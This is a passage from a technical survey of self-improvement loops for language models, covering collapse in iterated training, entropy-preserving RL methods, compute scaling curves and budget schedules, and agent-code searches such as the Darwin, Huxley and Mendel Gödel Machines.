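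B_t = r²s · [1 − (s/(s + τ))^(t+1)]²,

and it grows towards r²s, the error of a model that has learned nothing. The noise error shrinks by a factor of roughly 1 + τ per round, although each round adds a little new error because its inputs are a random sample.

With s = 25, r = 1, twice as many features as examples (τ = 1) and a noise variance of 4 in the original labels, their formulas give these errors:

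| Round | Lost signal | Noise | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 4.04 | 4.07 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 2.05 | 2.19 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 0.18 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 3.07 | 0.04 | 3.11 |

The best stopping point is round 3. If the noise variance were 16, it would be round 5, because there would be more noise to remove. If the inputs varied equally in all directions, there would be no such turning point, and with more examples than features, each model would copy the last one exactly.

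The result is a proof about linear regression, so it is not a sound basis for choosing the number of rounds for a language model. It does show that a loop that never returns to outside data can improve at first and then decline, even without a biased judge or a faulty reward, because each model learns from an incomplete copy of the one before.

### Preserving entropy

The traditional remedy for low entropy is to add an entropy bonus to the training objective. When Cui and colleagues tried this, bonus weights of 0.001 or less had little effect, and a weight of 0.01 made entropy rise sharply. A weight of 0.005 kept entropy steady but didn't improve accuracy over other methods. A KL penalty for moving away from the original model also stabilised entropy, but it lowered accuracy. Yue and colleagues found that a small KL penalty barely changed pass@1 but greatly reduced pass@128, so in practice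 the penalty did not provide the protection expected in theory.

Other methods control updates to particular tokens. Standard training stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by 20% since the model wrote the answers. Clip-higher raises that limit to 28%, which lets the probabilities of rare tokens rise further. Cui and colleagues instead targeted the few tokens with the highest covariance, since these reduce entropy the most. Their Clip-Cov method leaves some of these tokens out of the update, and their KL-Cov method penalises changes to those tokens' probabilities. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

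| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| Clip-higher | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

These methods add only a few lines of code and affect between 2 in 10,000 and 2 in 1,000 tokens. After entropy had levelled off in standard training, it stayed more than ten times as high with KL-Cov. There is also some evidence that KL-Cov preserves coverage. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a model trained with KL-Cov solved 94.0% of MATH-500 problems within 64 attempts. A model trained with a rival method, DAPO, solved 92.6%, although it had the best accuracy on a single attempt.

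The main drawback is the risk of instability. In the same paper, a Clip-Cov run fell from 60.8% on MATH-500 at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and never recovered. The model's answers had grown until they hit the length limit, so almost none of them reached a final answer. Because nearly every attempt failed, the rewards gave the loop almost nothing to learn from. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes the wider danger as entropy explosion, in which random variation overwhelms the useful part of the updates. It also reports that clip-higher prevents entropy collapse but not a later stall.

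### Restarting, mixing in old tasks and stopping early

Restarting every round from the original weights keeps small losses from accumulating, but the model must then relearn everything that earlier rounds added. Gu and colleagues' evidence that restarts preserve variety comes from unfiltered text, so it applies only indirectly to loops with correct rewards.

Replay means mixing old training data into each new round so that the model continues to train on earlier tasks. Keeping old data stopped Gerstgrasser and colleagues' language models from getting worse, but each round took more compute than the last. In a similar test on skills, Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 coding problems to their mathematics problems, which improved the Qwen model's coding but not every other subject. Developers would therefore need tasks and reliable checks for each skill they want to protect.

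Early stopping saves compute, but it prevents only the losses that would have come later. In Cui and colleagues' runs, stopping after a third of the steps would have kept 93% of the accuracy gain, but 94% of the entropy loss would already have occurred. In Yue and colleagues' run, pass@1 was still rising while pass@256 fell, so no single stopping point was best for both.

Developers also need to know when to stop. Entropy is easy to record and can show when a model is losing variety. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as it stopped exploring. But in the 15-round R-Zero run, where the labels were majority votes, Wang and colleagues found that entropy, the variance of the rewards and two measures of varied wording all fluctuated and did not predict the decline. Tests of older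 skills and of pass@k at large k measure the losses directly, but they take a lot of compute, since 256 attempts at each of 500 problems means generating 128,000 answers for every checkpoint.

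## How much compute each further gain costs

Self-improvement loops already use a lot of compute, and testing adds to it. As a loop nears its limit, each extra point of accuracy takes more compute than the one before.

### The bill for one round

To generate a token, a language model uses each of its weights in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations per weight. Training takes about 6 operations per weight per token, because the software also has to calculate how each weight contributed to the error. For a model with N weights, a round therefore costs roughly

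C = 2N · Q · S · L + C_check + 6N · D

operations. Q is the number of tasks, S the number of attempts at each task, L the average number of tokens per attempt, and D the number of tokens the model trains on. C_check is the cost of checking.

In Bailey and colleagues' self-play run, a seven-billion-weight model generated about six billion tokens, so generation alone took

2 × (7 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10⁹) = 8.4 × 10¹⁹ operations.

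Training once on all the tokens a loop generates would take three times as many operations as generating them. If the loop keeps only a tenth of those tokens for training, generation takes over three times as many operations as training.

Checking answers with a proof checker or an answer key adds little compute, but checking them with a model can account for most of the total. Qi and colleagues' models judged each answer 16 times. If each judgement is as long as the answer, checking takes at least 16 times as many operations as generation.

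Operation counts are also an imperfect guide to hardware time. A processor that sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish the 8.4 × 10¹⁹ operations in 58 hours, but generation seldom runs that fast because the model has to finish one token before it can start the next. In Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a typical run used 64 GPUs only to generate answers and another 16 for training. If both groups were fully busy and the model trained on every token, each training GPU did about 12 times as many useful operations per hour as each generating GPU. At a twelfth of the speed, the same 8.4 × 10¹⁹ operations would take 700 hours.

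### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems with checkable answers and fitted the results with

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where C is the compute used so far, here in GPU-hours, and R is accuracy on held-out problems. R₀ is the starting accuracy and A is the ceiling that accuracy approaches with unlimited compute. At the midpoint C_mid, the model has made half of the possible gain. The exponent B sets how steeply accuracy rises around that point. Bailey and colleagues also estimated their loop's ceiling from a saturating curve.

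Suppose a model starts at 30%, with a ceiling of 60%, a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours and a steepness of 1.

| GPU-hours so far | Accuracy | GPU-hours per extra point since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 45% | 667 |
| 20,000 | 50% | 2,000 |
| 40,000 | 54% | 5,000 |
| 80,000 | 57% | 15,000 |

The first row counts from the start of training, and the last accuracy is 56.7% before rounding. Reaching 59% accuracy would take 290,000 GPU-hours. If the steepness, B, were 2, the same model would reach 54% at 20,000 GPU-hours and 59.5% at 80,000. Late in a run, each doubling of compute divides the remaining distance to the ceiling by about 2^B.

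The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, including 100,000 for its longest run, which trained an eight-billion-parameter model. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of that run, and it closely predicted the second half, with an estimated ceiling of 64.5%. They also trained a much larger model for about 50,000 GPU-hours, and a fit to the first 16,000 predicted the rest well. When they repeated a shorter run three times, the estimated ceilings were within 1.5 points of their centre, so they treat differences of up to two points as noise.

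The predicted ceiling depended heavily on the choice of curve. A power law fitted to the same first half of the longest run, leaving out the first 1,500 hours, predicted that accuracy would eventually reach 100%. Leaving out the first 5,000 hours lowered that prediction to 74%, while the saturating curve's ceiling stayed at 64.5%.

This ceiling applies to one model, one training method and one collection of problems. The held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems, which makes the curve smoother but means it doesn't show some cases where gains fail to carry over to other problems. In runs with small batches, accuracy on the held-out problems kept rising after scores on outside benchmarks had stopped improving.

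### Raising the ceiling or getting there sooner

Several changes raised the ceiling. The table gives the fitted values for three variants and for the standard setup, which used 768 answers per update and allowed about 14,000 tokens per answer.

| Setup | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | Steepness | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2,542 | 1.92 | 61.0% |
| Batch of 2,048 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 64.5% |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 64.5% |
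| Larger model | 4,242 | 1.65 | 71.0% |

Longer answers raised the ceiling by 3.5 points, but the fitted curves imply that reaching 90% of the possible gain takes about 36,000 GPU-hours, compared with 8,000 for the standard setup. A developer with only a few thousand GPU-hours would do better with the shorter answers. Short trial runs can therefore lead researchers to choose the wrong method unless they also estimate where each one will level off.

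The larger model, Llama 4 Scout, is a mixture of experts, so it uses only some of its weights for each token. It surpassed the eight-billion-weight model's accuracy with a sixth as much training compute. This comparison excludes the extra compute used to build the larger model.

Some software details mattered as much as these larger changes. The programs that generate answers and those that train the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, which distorts the updates. Using more precise 32-bit arithmetic in the model's final layer reduced this mismatch and raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Replacing DAPO's loss function with CISPO's also raised the ceiling substantially. Khatri and colleagues found that other choices, such as how to average the loss over answers or rescale the advantages, mainly affected how fast the model improved.

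The choices do not divide cleanly into those that affect the ceiling and those that affect speed. After combining the best choices into a method called ScaleRL, the researchers undid them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. All the ceilings stayed within the two-point margin, even without the more precise arithmetic or the new loss function, so the benefit of each choice depends on the rest of the method. The paper is also inconsistent about PipelineRL, which sends new weights to the generating GPUs as soon as they are ready, even halfway through an answer. The abstract lists this kind of choice among those that mainly affect speed, but according to an appendix, PipelineRL also changes the ceiling.

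Less stable methods failed before they got near a ceiling. The study's initial method broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, once more than 10% of answers hit the length limit. Another, modelled on DeepSeek's published method, became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours. More compute then made the models worse, even if a curve fitted to the earlier results would have predicted further gains.

### Straight lines and power laws

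A run has to be long before it shows where accuracy will level off. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, therefore used a straight line in the logarithm of compute,

R(C) = R_ref + b · log₁₀(C/C_ref),

where R_ref is the accuracy at a reference amount of compute C_ref, and b is the gain from each tenfold increase. The line approximates the middle of the saturating curve. In the worked example, a line through the results at 10,000 and 20,000 hours predicts 55% at 40,000, close to the true 54%. At 160,000 hours it predicts 65%, although the true figure is 58% and the ceiling is 60%.

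Cheng and colleagues fitted a straight line and a curve that levels off to the first 200 steps of two training runs, then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The two fits were almost identical over the first 200 steps. After that, the model trained only on mathematics followed the straight line more closely, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Predictions were reliable for mathematics tests but erratic for coding and planning.

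A power law describes errors instead of accuracy. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained 63 models on mathematics problems and found that the share of wrong answers L followed

log L = −k · log C + E,

where k and E are constants for a given model size. Every doubling of compute then removes the same percentage of the remaining errors, or about 7% if k is 0.1. Larger models had a higher k, but the increase slowed beyond 32 billion weights.

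This law fitted very closely and predicted later stages of training from earlier ones. But it assumes that errors can shrink towards zero, which proved wrong when Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to their long run. All three curves can closely fit the rising part of a run, so only longer runs can show whether there is a ceiling and how high it is.

### Why long tasks give less feedback per token

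A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, however many tokens the attempt took. If a model succeeds with probability p, the average information in the score is its entropy,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A pass-or-fail attempt with success probability p yields an average of one bit of information at p = 0.5 and about 0.08 bits at p = 0.01. A success at p = 0.01 carries 6.6 bits because it is unlikely, but about 99 in 100 attempts fail, and each failure carries almost no information because it was expected.

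Longer tasks usually also have lower success rates. Suppose each step of a task takes 1,000 tokens and the model gets each step right 95% of the time. It completes a 10-step task on 60% of attempts, but a 90-step task on only 1%. Each 90,000-token attempt at the longer task yields about 0.08 bits of information. A 1,000-token task that the model solves half the time yields a full bit per attempt, which is about 1,100 times as much information per token. The model also has to generate about nine million tokens for each success on the 90-step task.

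Shen and colleagues used this kind of reward to train small models on chess puzzles. A model earned 1 if it found every move in the solution and 0 otherwise, even if it missed only the last move. Training improved the moves the models considered, but they still struggled with lines of more than five moves. Sparse feedback is one possible reason, though the researchers didn't compare this reward with a reward for each correct move.

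Rewarding individual steps would provide more information. In the 90-step example, the score for one step carries 0.29 bits, so scoring every step gives up to 26 bits per attempt, compared with 0.08 for scoring only the final result. The difficulty is checking whether unfinished work is likely to succeed. A chess engine can do this for a position, but a half-written program or proof may look wrong and still lead to a solution. If a model scores the steps, training can reinforce outputs that exploit that model's errors.

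Textual feedback can also carry much more than one bit. A compiler's error message, for example, can identify the faulty line and the reason the code failed to compile. To benefit from the message, the model has to read it and try again, which uses more tokens. The loop then has to train the model to succeed without the message, or the improvement lasts only for that attempt.

Distillation trains a model to imitate a teacher's output, such as the DeepSeek-R1 solutions in Yue and colleagues' comparison, so every token provides a training target. The teacher can be the same model with the answer added to its prompt, as in STaR's rationalization. But this requires a known answer, and reasoning written to fit that answer may be unsound.

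The ceilings in Khatri and colleagues' study are for training with pass-or-fail rewards. They leave denser rewards and verifiers that write out their reasoning to future work, so their curves don't show how far either would raise the ceilings.

### More attempts or more updates

Developers with a fixed budget have to choose between making more attempts at each problem and updating the model more often. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied this choice in experiments that took about 120,000 hours on Nvidia H200 GPUs. They measured the budget in attempts,

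C = P · n · M,

where P is the number of problems per update, n is the number of attempts at each problem, and M is the number of updates. With 32 problems per update, a budget of about a million attempts pays for 4,096 updates with 8 attempts per problem, or 64 updates with 512.

Small values of n, the number of attempts per problem, did best on small compute budgets because they let the model start learning from frequent updates. As the budget grew, the best n rose and then levelled off. On problems that the original model solved 30% to 60% of the time, it levelled off at around 512, and even 2,048 attempts did not help further. The best n was lower on problems that the model solved at most about 6% of the time. The model failed every attempt at many of these problems, so extra attempts at them used compute that could have gone to more updates on the problems it was starting to solve.

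The best n also depends on the goal. On the hard problems, finding at least one correct answer in four attempts required a larger n than getting all four right, while the reverse was true on the easier problems.

More attempts per problem help partly by reducing interference, in which learning one problem undoes progress on another. With few attempts, the model ended training with a success rate near zero on some of the easier problems, which it had originally solved at least 30% of the time. Progress was more even across problems when the model made more attempts at each.

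The number of problems per update mattered less than the number of attempts per problem. On the easier set, changing the number of problems moved accuracy by 1.9%, compared with 9.2% for changing the number of attempts. Khatri and colleagues found little effect from either when they varied attempts per problem from 8 to 32 and kept the total number of attempts per update fixed. The two results are compatible because *IsoCompute Playbook* tested up to 2,048 attempts per problem. Other settings may also have to change with the budget. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the best model size, batch size and learning rate follow power laws in training compute.

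Extra compute helps less when there are too few training problems. With 6,000 problems, *IsoCompute Playbook* found gains up to 512 attempts per problem, but with 500 problems, 256 attempts worked best and 512 led to overfitting. Reusing problems is still much less harmful here than repeating data in pre-training. Tan and colleagues kept the total amount of training fixed and found no significant loss from using each problem up to 25 times, though 100 times caused overfitting. One likely reason is that the model writes new answers on each pass, so it doesn't keep training on identical text.

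### Spending more in later rounds

Loops that alternate between generating a dataset and fine-tuning on it also have to divide their budget between rounds. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Spend Wisely*, express the total cost as

C = Σₜ (c_g · Nₜ + c_t · nₜ),

where Nₜ is the number of answers generated in round t, nₜ is the number kept for training, and c_g and c_t are the costs of generating an answer and training on it. With the operation counts above, and if all answers are equally long, each kept answer costs 2/a + 6 units, where a is the share that passes the filter. That is 10 units if half the answers pass and 26 if only a tenth do.

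They first work out the best schedule for a model that generates numbers from a bell curve with an adjustable mean θ and a fixed variance σ². The target is zero, and the filter keeps a number x with probability exp(−x²/2κ²), so a smaller κ makes it stricter. After each round, the new mean is the average of the kept numbers:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ/g + noise, where g = 1 + σ²/κ²

and the noise has variance σ²/(g · nₜ). Each round divides the existing error by g, including any noise from earlier rounds. Noise in the last round stays in full, so the last round needs the most data. For a fixed total number of kept answers, the best schedule multiplies nₜ by g each round.

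If σ = κ = 1, then g = 2. Splitting a budget of 700 kept numbers equally over three rounds leaves a final noise variance of 0.0028. Using 100, 200 and 400 lowers it to 0.0022, a 22% reduction with the same budget. Over ten rounds, the equal split would leave more than three times the noise variance of the growing schedule.

*Spend Wisely* also proves a more general result. If a loop keeps the same number of answers, n₀, in every round, the final reward has at least a one-in-four chance of falling short of the best possible by an amount proportional to 1/√n₀, however many rounds the loop runs. If the number grows steadily instead, the reward can get arbitrarily close to the best possible. This helps explain some stalls, but it assumes that training can reach the best model and that the reward measures the right thing. More samples would not help a loop whose verifier is biased.

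In the language-model test, Llama-3-8B generated solutions to school mathematics problems, and the software kept those with correct final answers. The number kept started at 2,560 and doubled every round. The table compares this doubling schedule with the best of three constant and three linearly growing schedules, chosen separately for each difficulty level.

| Schedule | Standard problems | Harder | Hardest |
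|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.6% | 35.0% | 15.7% |
| Constant | 64.0% | 41.7% | 18.8% |
| Linear growth | 64.2% | 40.8% | 19.2% |
| Doubling | 65.7% | 47.3% | 20.7% |

Doubling did best at every level, but by less than two points at two of them. The researchers also chose the doubling schedule from several they had tried, which favours it somewhat. STaR similarly lengthens training by 20% a round, which is slower exponential growth.

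Under this schedule, if the filter's pass rate stays the same, each round takes twice as much compute as the one before and slightly more than all earlier rounds combined. A tenth round would take 512 times as much as the first. If the pass rate rises as the model improves, generating each kept answer takes less compute, but training on it takes the same amount.

None of these studies compares using compute for better checking with using it for more attempts. *IsoCompute Playbook* and *Spend Wisely* both used exact answers in their mathematics experiments, so checking took almost no compute. Their schedules may not suit a loop that uses a model to judge every answer.

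### Starting from a better model

Compute spent on pre-training also affects how much a loop can achieve. Shen and colleagues pre-trained chess models of different sizes on human games, then trained them on puzzles with reinforcement learning. Models that predicted human moves better before reinforcement learning also solved more puzzles after it. Models pre-trained on more games gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute.

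When total compute was small, pre-training was the better use of it, because a weak model seldom solved a puzzle and so had little to learn from during reinforcement learning. With more compute, reinforcement learning deserved a bigger share. For the smallest model in this comparison, the share that gave the best accuracy on a single attempt rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. For the larger models, reinforcement learning barely improved the chance of solving a puzzle within 16 attempts, and more pre-training was often a better use of compute.

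The exact shares may not carry over to language models. Shen and colleagues found similar links between pre-training and later gains in a one-billion-weight mathematics model, but didn't work out how best to divide its compute. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, only 3.75% of its pre-training compute. They also cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute from OpenAI's o1 to o3, so developers were already moving towards giving it a larger share.

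## Loops that rewrite prompts, memory and agent code

A developer can also run a self-improvement loop by changing only the scaffold, not the model's weights. Most of the compute then goes to testing. Trying 80 versions of an agent on 60 tasks each takes 4,800 attempts, and an attempt at a software task usually takes many calls to the model. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) limits each attempt to 300 seconds and $10. If every attempt reached the $10 limit, 4,800 attempts would cost $48,000.

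### Rewriting instructions

The simplest of these loops edits text. GEPA, a prompt optimiser from 2025, runs a system on a small batch of tasks, and a model reads the attempts and rewrites part of the instructions. GEPA then tests the new instructions on separate validation tasks and repeats the process. A transcript of each attempt gives the model more information than a pass-or-fail score.

But a rewrite can also destroy instructions that were working. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 180 reasoning questions. The model got 79.4% right using a three-line "playbook" of instructions. Rong He then showed it one of its failures with the correct answer and had it write a new playbook. Thirty attempts, each starting from the original playbook, produced 27 usable new ones.

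The new playbooks fixed 52% of the failures the model had seen and 27% of its other failures. But accuracy fell by an average of 19 points, as a typical rewrite corrected about 10 wrong answers and broke about 44 right ones.

Much of the damage came from losing one line, an instruction to keep reasoning short and end with the answer in a fixed format. More than half of the broken answers ran out of space, used another format or had no answer line. Playbooks that kept the line lost 4.9 points on average, while those that changed it lost 26.0. More lenient scoring with a higher length limit recovered about half of the overall loss, so format and length problems did not account for the rest.

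In a second experiment, He moved this line to a place the model couldn't edit. Rewrites of a playbook with no deliberate faults then changed accuracy on new questions by no more than a point on average. The two experiments differed in other ways, but the result supports keeping output rules outside the text that a loop can change. Restricting each edit to one section of the playbook was less reliable. It slightly reduced broken answers for Qwen3-4B but increased them for another small model, Phi-4-mini.

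The second experiment also compared GEPA with two simpler loops. One rewrote the whole playbook and the other edited one section at a time. Both kept a new version if its validation score didn't drop. GEPA had a budget of 2,880 question attempts, matched to the whole-rewrite loop. When the starting playbook contained a planted fault, a rule to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten, all three methods removed it and gained between 13.3 and 14.5 points on held-out questions. Without the planted fault, none gained even one point on average. The experiment used one small model and four GEPA runs per playbook, so it doesn't show that the methods are equally good. It does suggest that gains depend more on whether there is a fault the text can fix than on how the loop searches for it.

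### Searching through versions of an agent

A loop that can rewrite agent code has more to change. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* describes a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are impractical for real software, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a coding test.

Their search begins with one simple agent, which consists of a frozen language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. Every version that can still edit code goes into an archive. In each iteration, the software picks a parent from the archive with a probability proportional to

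σ(10(s − 0.5)) / (1 + c), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

s is the parent's score and c is the number of children it already has. An agent with a score of 50% and no children is about ten times as likely to be picked as a childless one with 20%. Once it has nine children, the two are about equally likely. Weak agents therefore keep some chance of producing descendants, which matters because the path to the best agent passed through versions that scored worse than their parents.

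A reasoning model usually reads the record of one task the parent failed and proposes a general improvement. The parent then makes that change to a copy of its own code. The new agent attempts 10 tasks, and if it passes this stage, it attempts 50 more. Only the strongest agents go on to 200 tasks. Testing in stages avoids running more evaluations on versions that obviously don't work.

After 80 iterations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. This agent could view files by line numbers and replace exact pieces of text, while the first agent could only handle whole files. It also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best one.

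The archive made a large difference. A search that always edited the latest working version never got above 23.3%, while one in which the original agent made all the edits reached about 39%. A full run took about two weeks and, according to Zhang and colleagues, cost a significant amount in fees for model calls.

Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. On Polyglot, which has programming exercises in several languages, the agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9%, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. An agent developed on Polyglot scored 30.7% there but only 24.5% on SWE-bench, where the starting score was 20.0%.

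### Dividing a fixed budget of tests

The Darwin search tests every new agent on a whole batch of tasks, even if the agent fails the first nine. It also relies on the assumption that high-scoring agents produce good descendants. But in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found only a weak correlation between an agent's own score and how well its descendants eventually did.

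They instead rate an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. If the clade has passed S task attempts and failed F, its rating is

S / (S + F).

Suppose agent A passed 12 of 20 tasks and its descendants passed 2 of 20, while agent B passed 9 of 20 and its descendants passed 26 of 40. A's own pass rate is higher than B's (60% against 45%), but the search will usually edit B next because B's clade, meaning B and its descendants together, has a higher pass rate than A's (58% against 35%).

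The software draws a random number for each agent from a Beta distribution based on S and F, then edits the agent with the highest draw. The draws vary widely for clades with few results, and vary less as the budget runs out. The software chooses which agent to test in a similar way, but uses each agent's own results. Each test is a single task, so the search can drop a failing agent early.

Another rule determines when the search creates a new agent instead of testing existing ones. After N tests, the search adds an agent whenever the archive contains no more than N^α agents, where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.6, the archive can grow to about 24 agents after 200 tests and about 63 after 1,000. At the end, the software returns the agent with the highest cautious estimate, a lower percentile like the one Iacob and colleagues used to choose evaluators.

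The Huxley search found an agent that solved 56.7% of 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 53.3% and 50.0% for the two earlier methods. The Darwin search used 2.38 times as many CPU-hours as the Huxley search. The reduction in compute is clearer than the gain in quality, because the Huxley agent solved only two more tasks than the runner-up.

A transfer test gives better evidence that the agent is good. Wang and colleagues developed an agent with GPT-5 mini, then ran it with GPT-5 on SWE-bench Lite, another set of repair tasks. The agent matched the best officially checked human-designed agents.

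### Why the winning score is too high

A search that picks the highest of many noisy scores tends to pick an agent that was lucky. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 60 tasks, the standard error of its score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 60) = 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points.

The highest of 80 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.43 standard deviations above the mean. If 80 agents are equally good, the one with the highest score will therefore appear about 16 points better than it is. A search could show a rise from 50% to 66% without improving anything.

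Real scores are usually less noisy than this, because agents solve some tasks almost every time and others almost never. He analysed the public records of the Darwin searches, including the run that kept no archive. There, the change in score from parent to child had a standard deviation of 3.3 points. If the edits had no effect, all the variation was noise in the two scores, or about 2.3 points in each. The coin-toss formula gives 5.2 points for an agent that solves 20% of 60 tasks. With noise of 2.3 points, the best of 80 equally good agents would score about 6 points above its true level, still more than many gains that papers report.

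The Polyglot run of the Darwin search shows the effect. Accuracy rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, a gain nearly a third smaller. The starting agent scored almost the same on both sets, so the 50 tasks were no easier for it. The winning agent had either been lucky on those tasks or become better suited to them than to the rest.

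Held-out tests correct the problem by scoring the chosen agent on tasks not used to choose it. Its earlier luck doesn't carry over, so the new score is as likely to be too low as too high. On 200 new tasks, the score of an agent with 50% accuracy would have a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. The correction fails if the developers return to the search because the score was disappointing, or test several finalists and report the best, because the held-out tasks then become part of the selection.

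*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) uses an objective that scores the final system once on a sealed set of tasks and subtracts a penalty for any gap between that score and the one that guided the search. But sealing tasks in a benchmark of fixed size leaves fewer to guide the search, which makes selection noisier.

### Predicting edits before running them

If most of the compute goes to testing, a cheap prediction of which edits will work could save much of it. Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, score each proposed change to an agent's code before running the changed agent. The score is

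v = w · x + b,

where x contains the parent's success rate and eight numbers that summarise the text of the edit, and w and b are constants. At each step, the system proposes eight edits, runs only the one with the highest score, and keeps the four best agents it has tested as parents.

Each run first fits the constants by making 96 practice edits and testing each one four times on 16 tasks. This takes 6,144 task attempts, or 66% to 72% of the budget. The remaining attempts are enough for the predictor to test 24 new agents. With the same total number of attempts, a search that chose parents by the Huxley rule tested 144 on Polyglot and 176 on HumanEval+, a set of short Python problems.

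The table gives average scores on held-out tasks over 12 runs.

| Model and benchmark | Starting agent | Huxley rule | Predicted edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | 81.2% | 85.1% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o, Polyglot | 22.0% | 25.7% | 28.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | 82.3% | 86.5% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | 57.4% | 64.0% | 65.2% |

Prediction scored slightly higher in every row. Its 1.9-point lead for GPT-4o on HumanEval+ could be chance, since the 95% interval runs from −0.9 to 4.7. The predictor's ranking of practice edits it hadn't trained on correlated only weakly with the measured ranking, at between 0.18 and 0.34.

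The comparison also leaves out one of the main ways the Huxley search reduces testing. Darzi and colleagues tested every new agent on the same full batch of 48 or 64 tasks, while the original method can stop testing an agent after a few. Their results therefore show that a rough predictor can make up for testing far fewer agents, but not that it would beat the original Huxley search.

### Learning more from tests already run

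Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, try to improve the edits. In the earlier searches, an edit typically starts from one agent's failure on one task. The Mendel search can also compare the agent's attempts at two tasks to look for a recurring weakness, or compare two agents' attempts at the same task so that the one that failed can adopt what the other did differently. The archive already contains records of these attempts, so the comparisons require no further tests.

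Suppose a failed task depends on ten parts of an agent's code, two of which are faulty. Changing one of the ten at random hits a faulty part 20% of the time. If a second failure has the same cause but shares only four parts with the first, including the two faulty ones, choosing from those four raises the chance to 50%. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this advantage, assuming the comparisons are sound.

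The Mendel and Huxley searches each got 200 task attempts and 24 new agents, and both used the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The first two rows of the table show results on the benchmarks that guided the search. The other rows show results for the finished agents on new benchmarks or with new models.

| Test | Starting agent | Huxley | Mendel |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
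| Polyglot subset | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| Polyglot agents on SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| Polyglot agents on SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |
| SWE-bench agents with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| SWE-bench agents with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0% | 70.0% | 75.0% |

On eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, the SWE-bench searches took about 95 hours and the Polyglot searches took 40 to 44 hours, with little difference between the methods.

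The five-point lead on SWE-bench Verified is a difference of three tasks. The lead on Polyglot is much larger, and a test on all 225 Polyglot tasks supports it. However, the Huxley agent did slightly worse than the starting agent on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, which suggests that its gain on Polyglot was partly brittle.

But in one of the study's own checks, the Mendel search ran without comparisons between agents and reached 74.6% on Polyglot, below the 77.9% of the Huxley search, which uses neither kind of comparison. Either the remaining kind of comparison lowered the score on its own, or single runs can differ by several points by chance. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited them to few independent runs.

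### Whether failure reports guide the edits

The Darwin and Mendel searches both rely on the idea that reading about a failure helps an agent make a better edit. A rising score doesn't prove this, because random changes could also raise the score if the search keeps only the ones that work. One researcher found a way to test the idea using the Darwin search's records.

When the search showed an agent a specific failed task, it had picked that task at random from the parent's failures. If the report made no difference, an edit should be no more likely to fix that task than any of the others. For each edit, He calculated

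d = Y(e) − average of Y over the parent's other failures,

where e is the failure shown and Y is 1 if the new agent solves a task and 0 if it doesn't. If reports direct the edits, d should be positive on average.

Of the 145 suitable edits in the records, 12 fixed the failure shown, while random changes would have fixed about 16. The repair rate was 8.3% for the failures shown and 11.6% for the others, with a 95% interval for the difference of −8.2 to +2.0 points. The test would probably have detected a real effect of 10 points but could easily have missed a small one.

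The reports may still have been useful, because the Darwin search aims for general improvements, and an edit that helps with every failure equally would have d = 0. In one run, three unrelated failures all led to the same sensible proposal, which was to let the agent edit a range of lines without rewriting the whole file.

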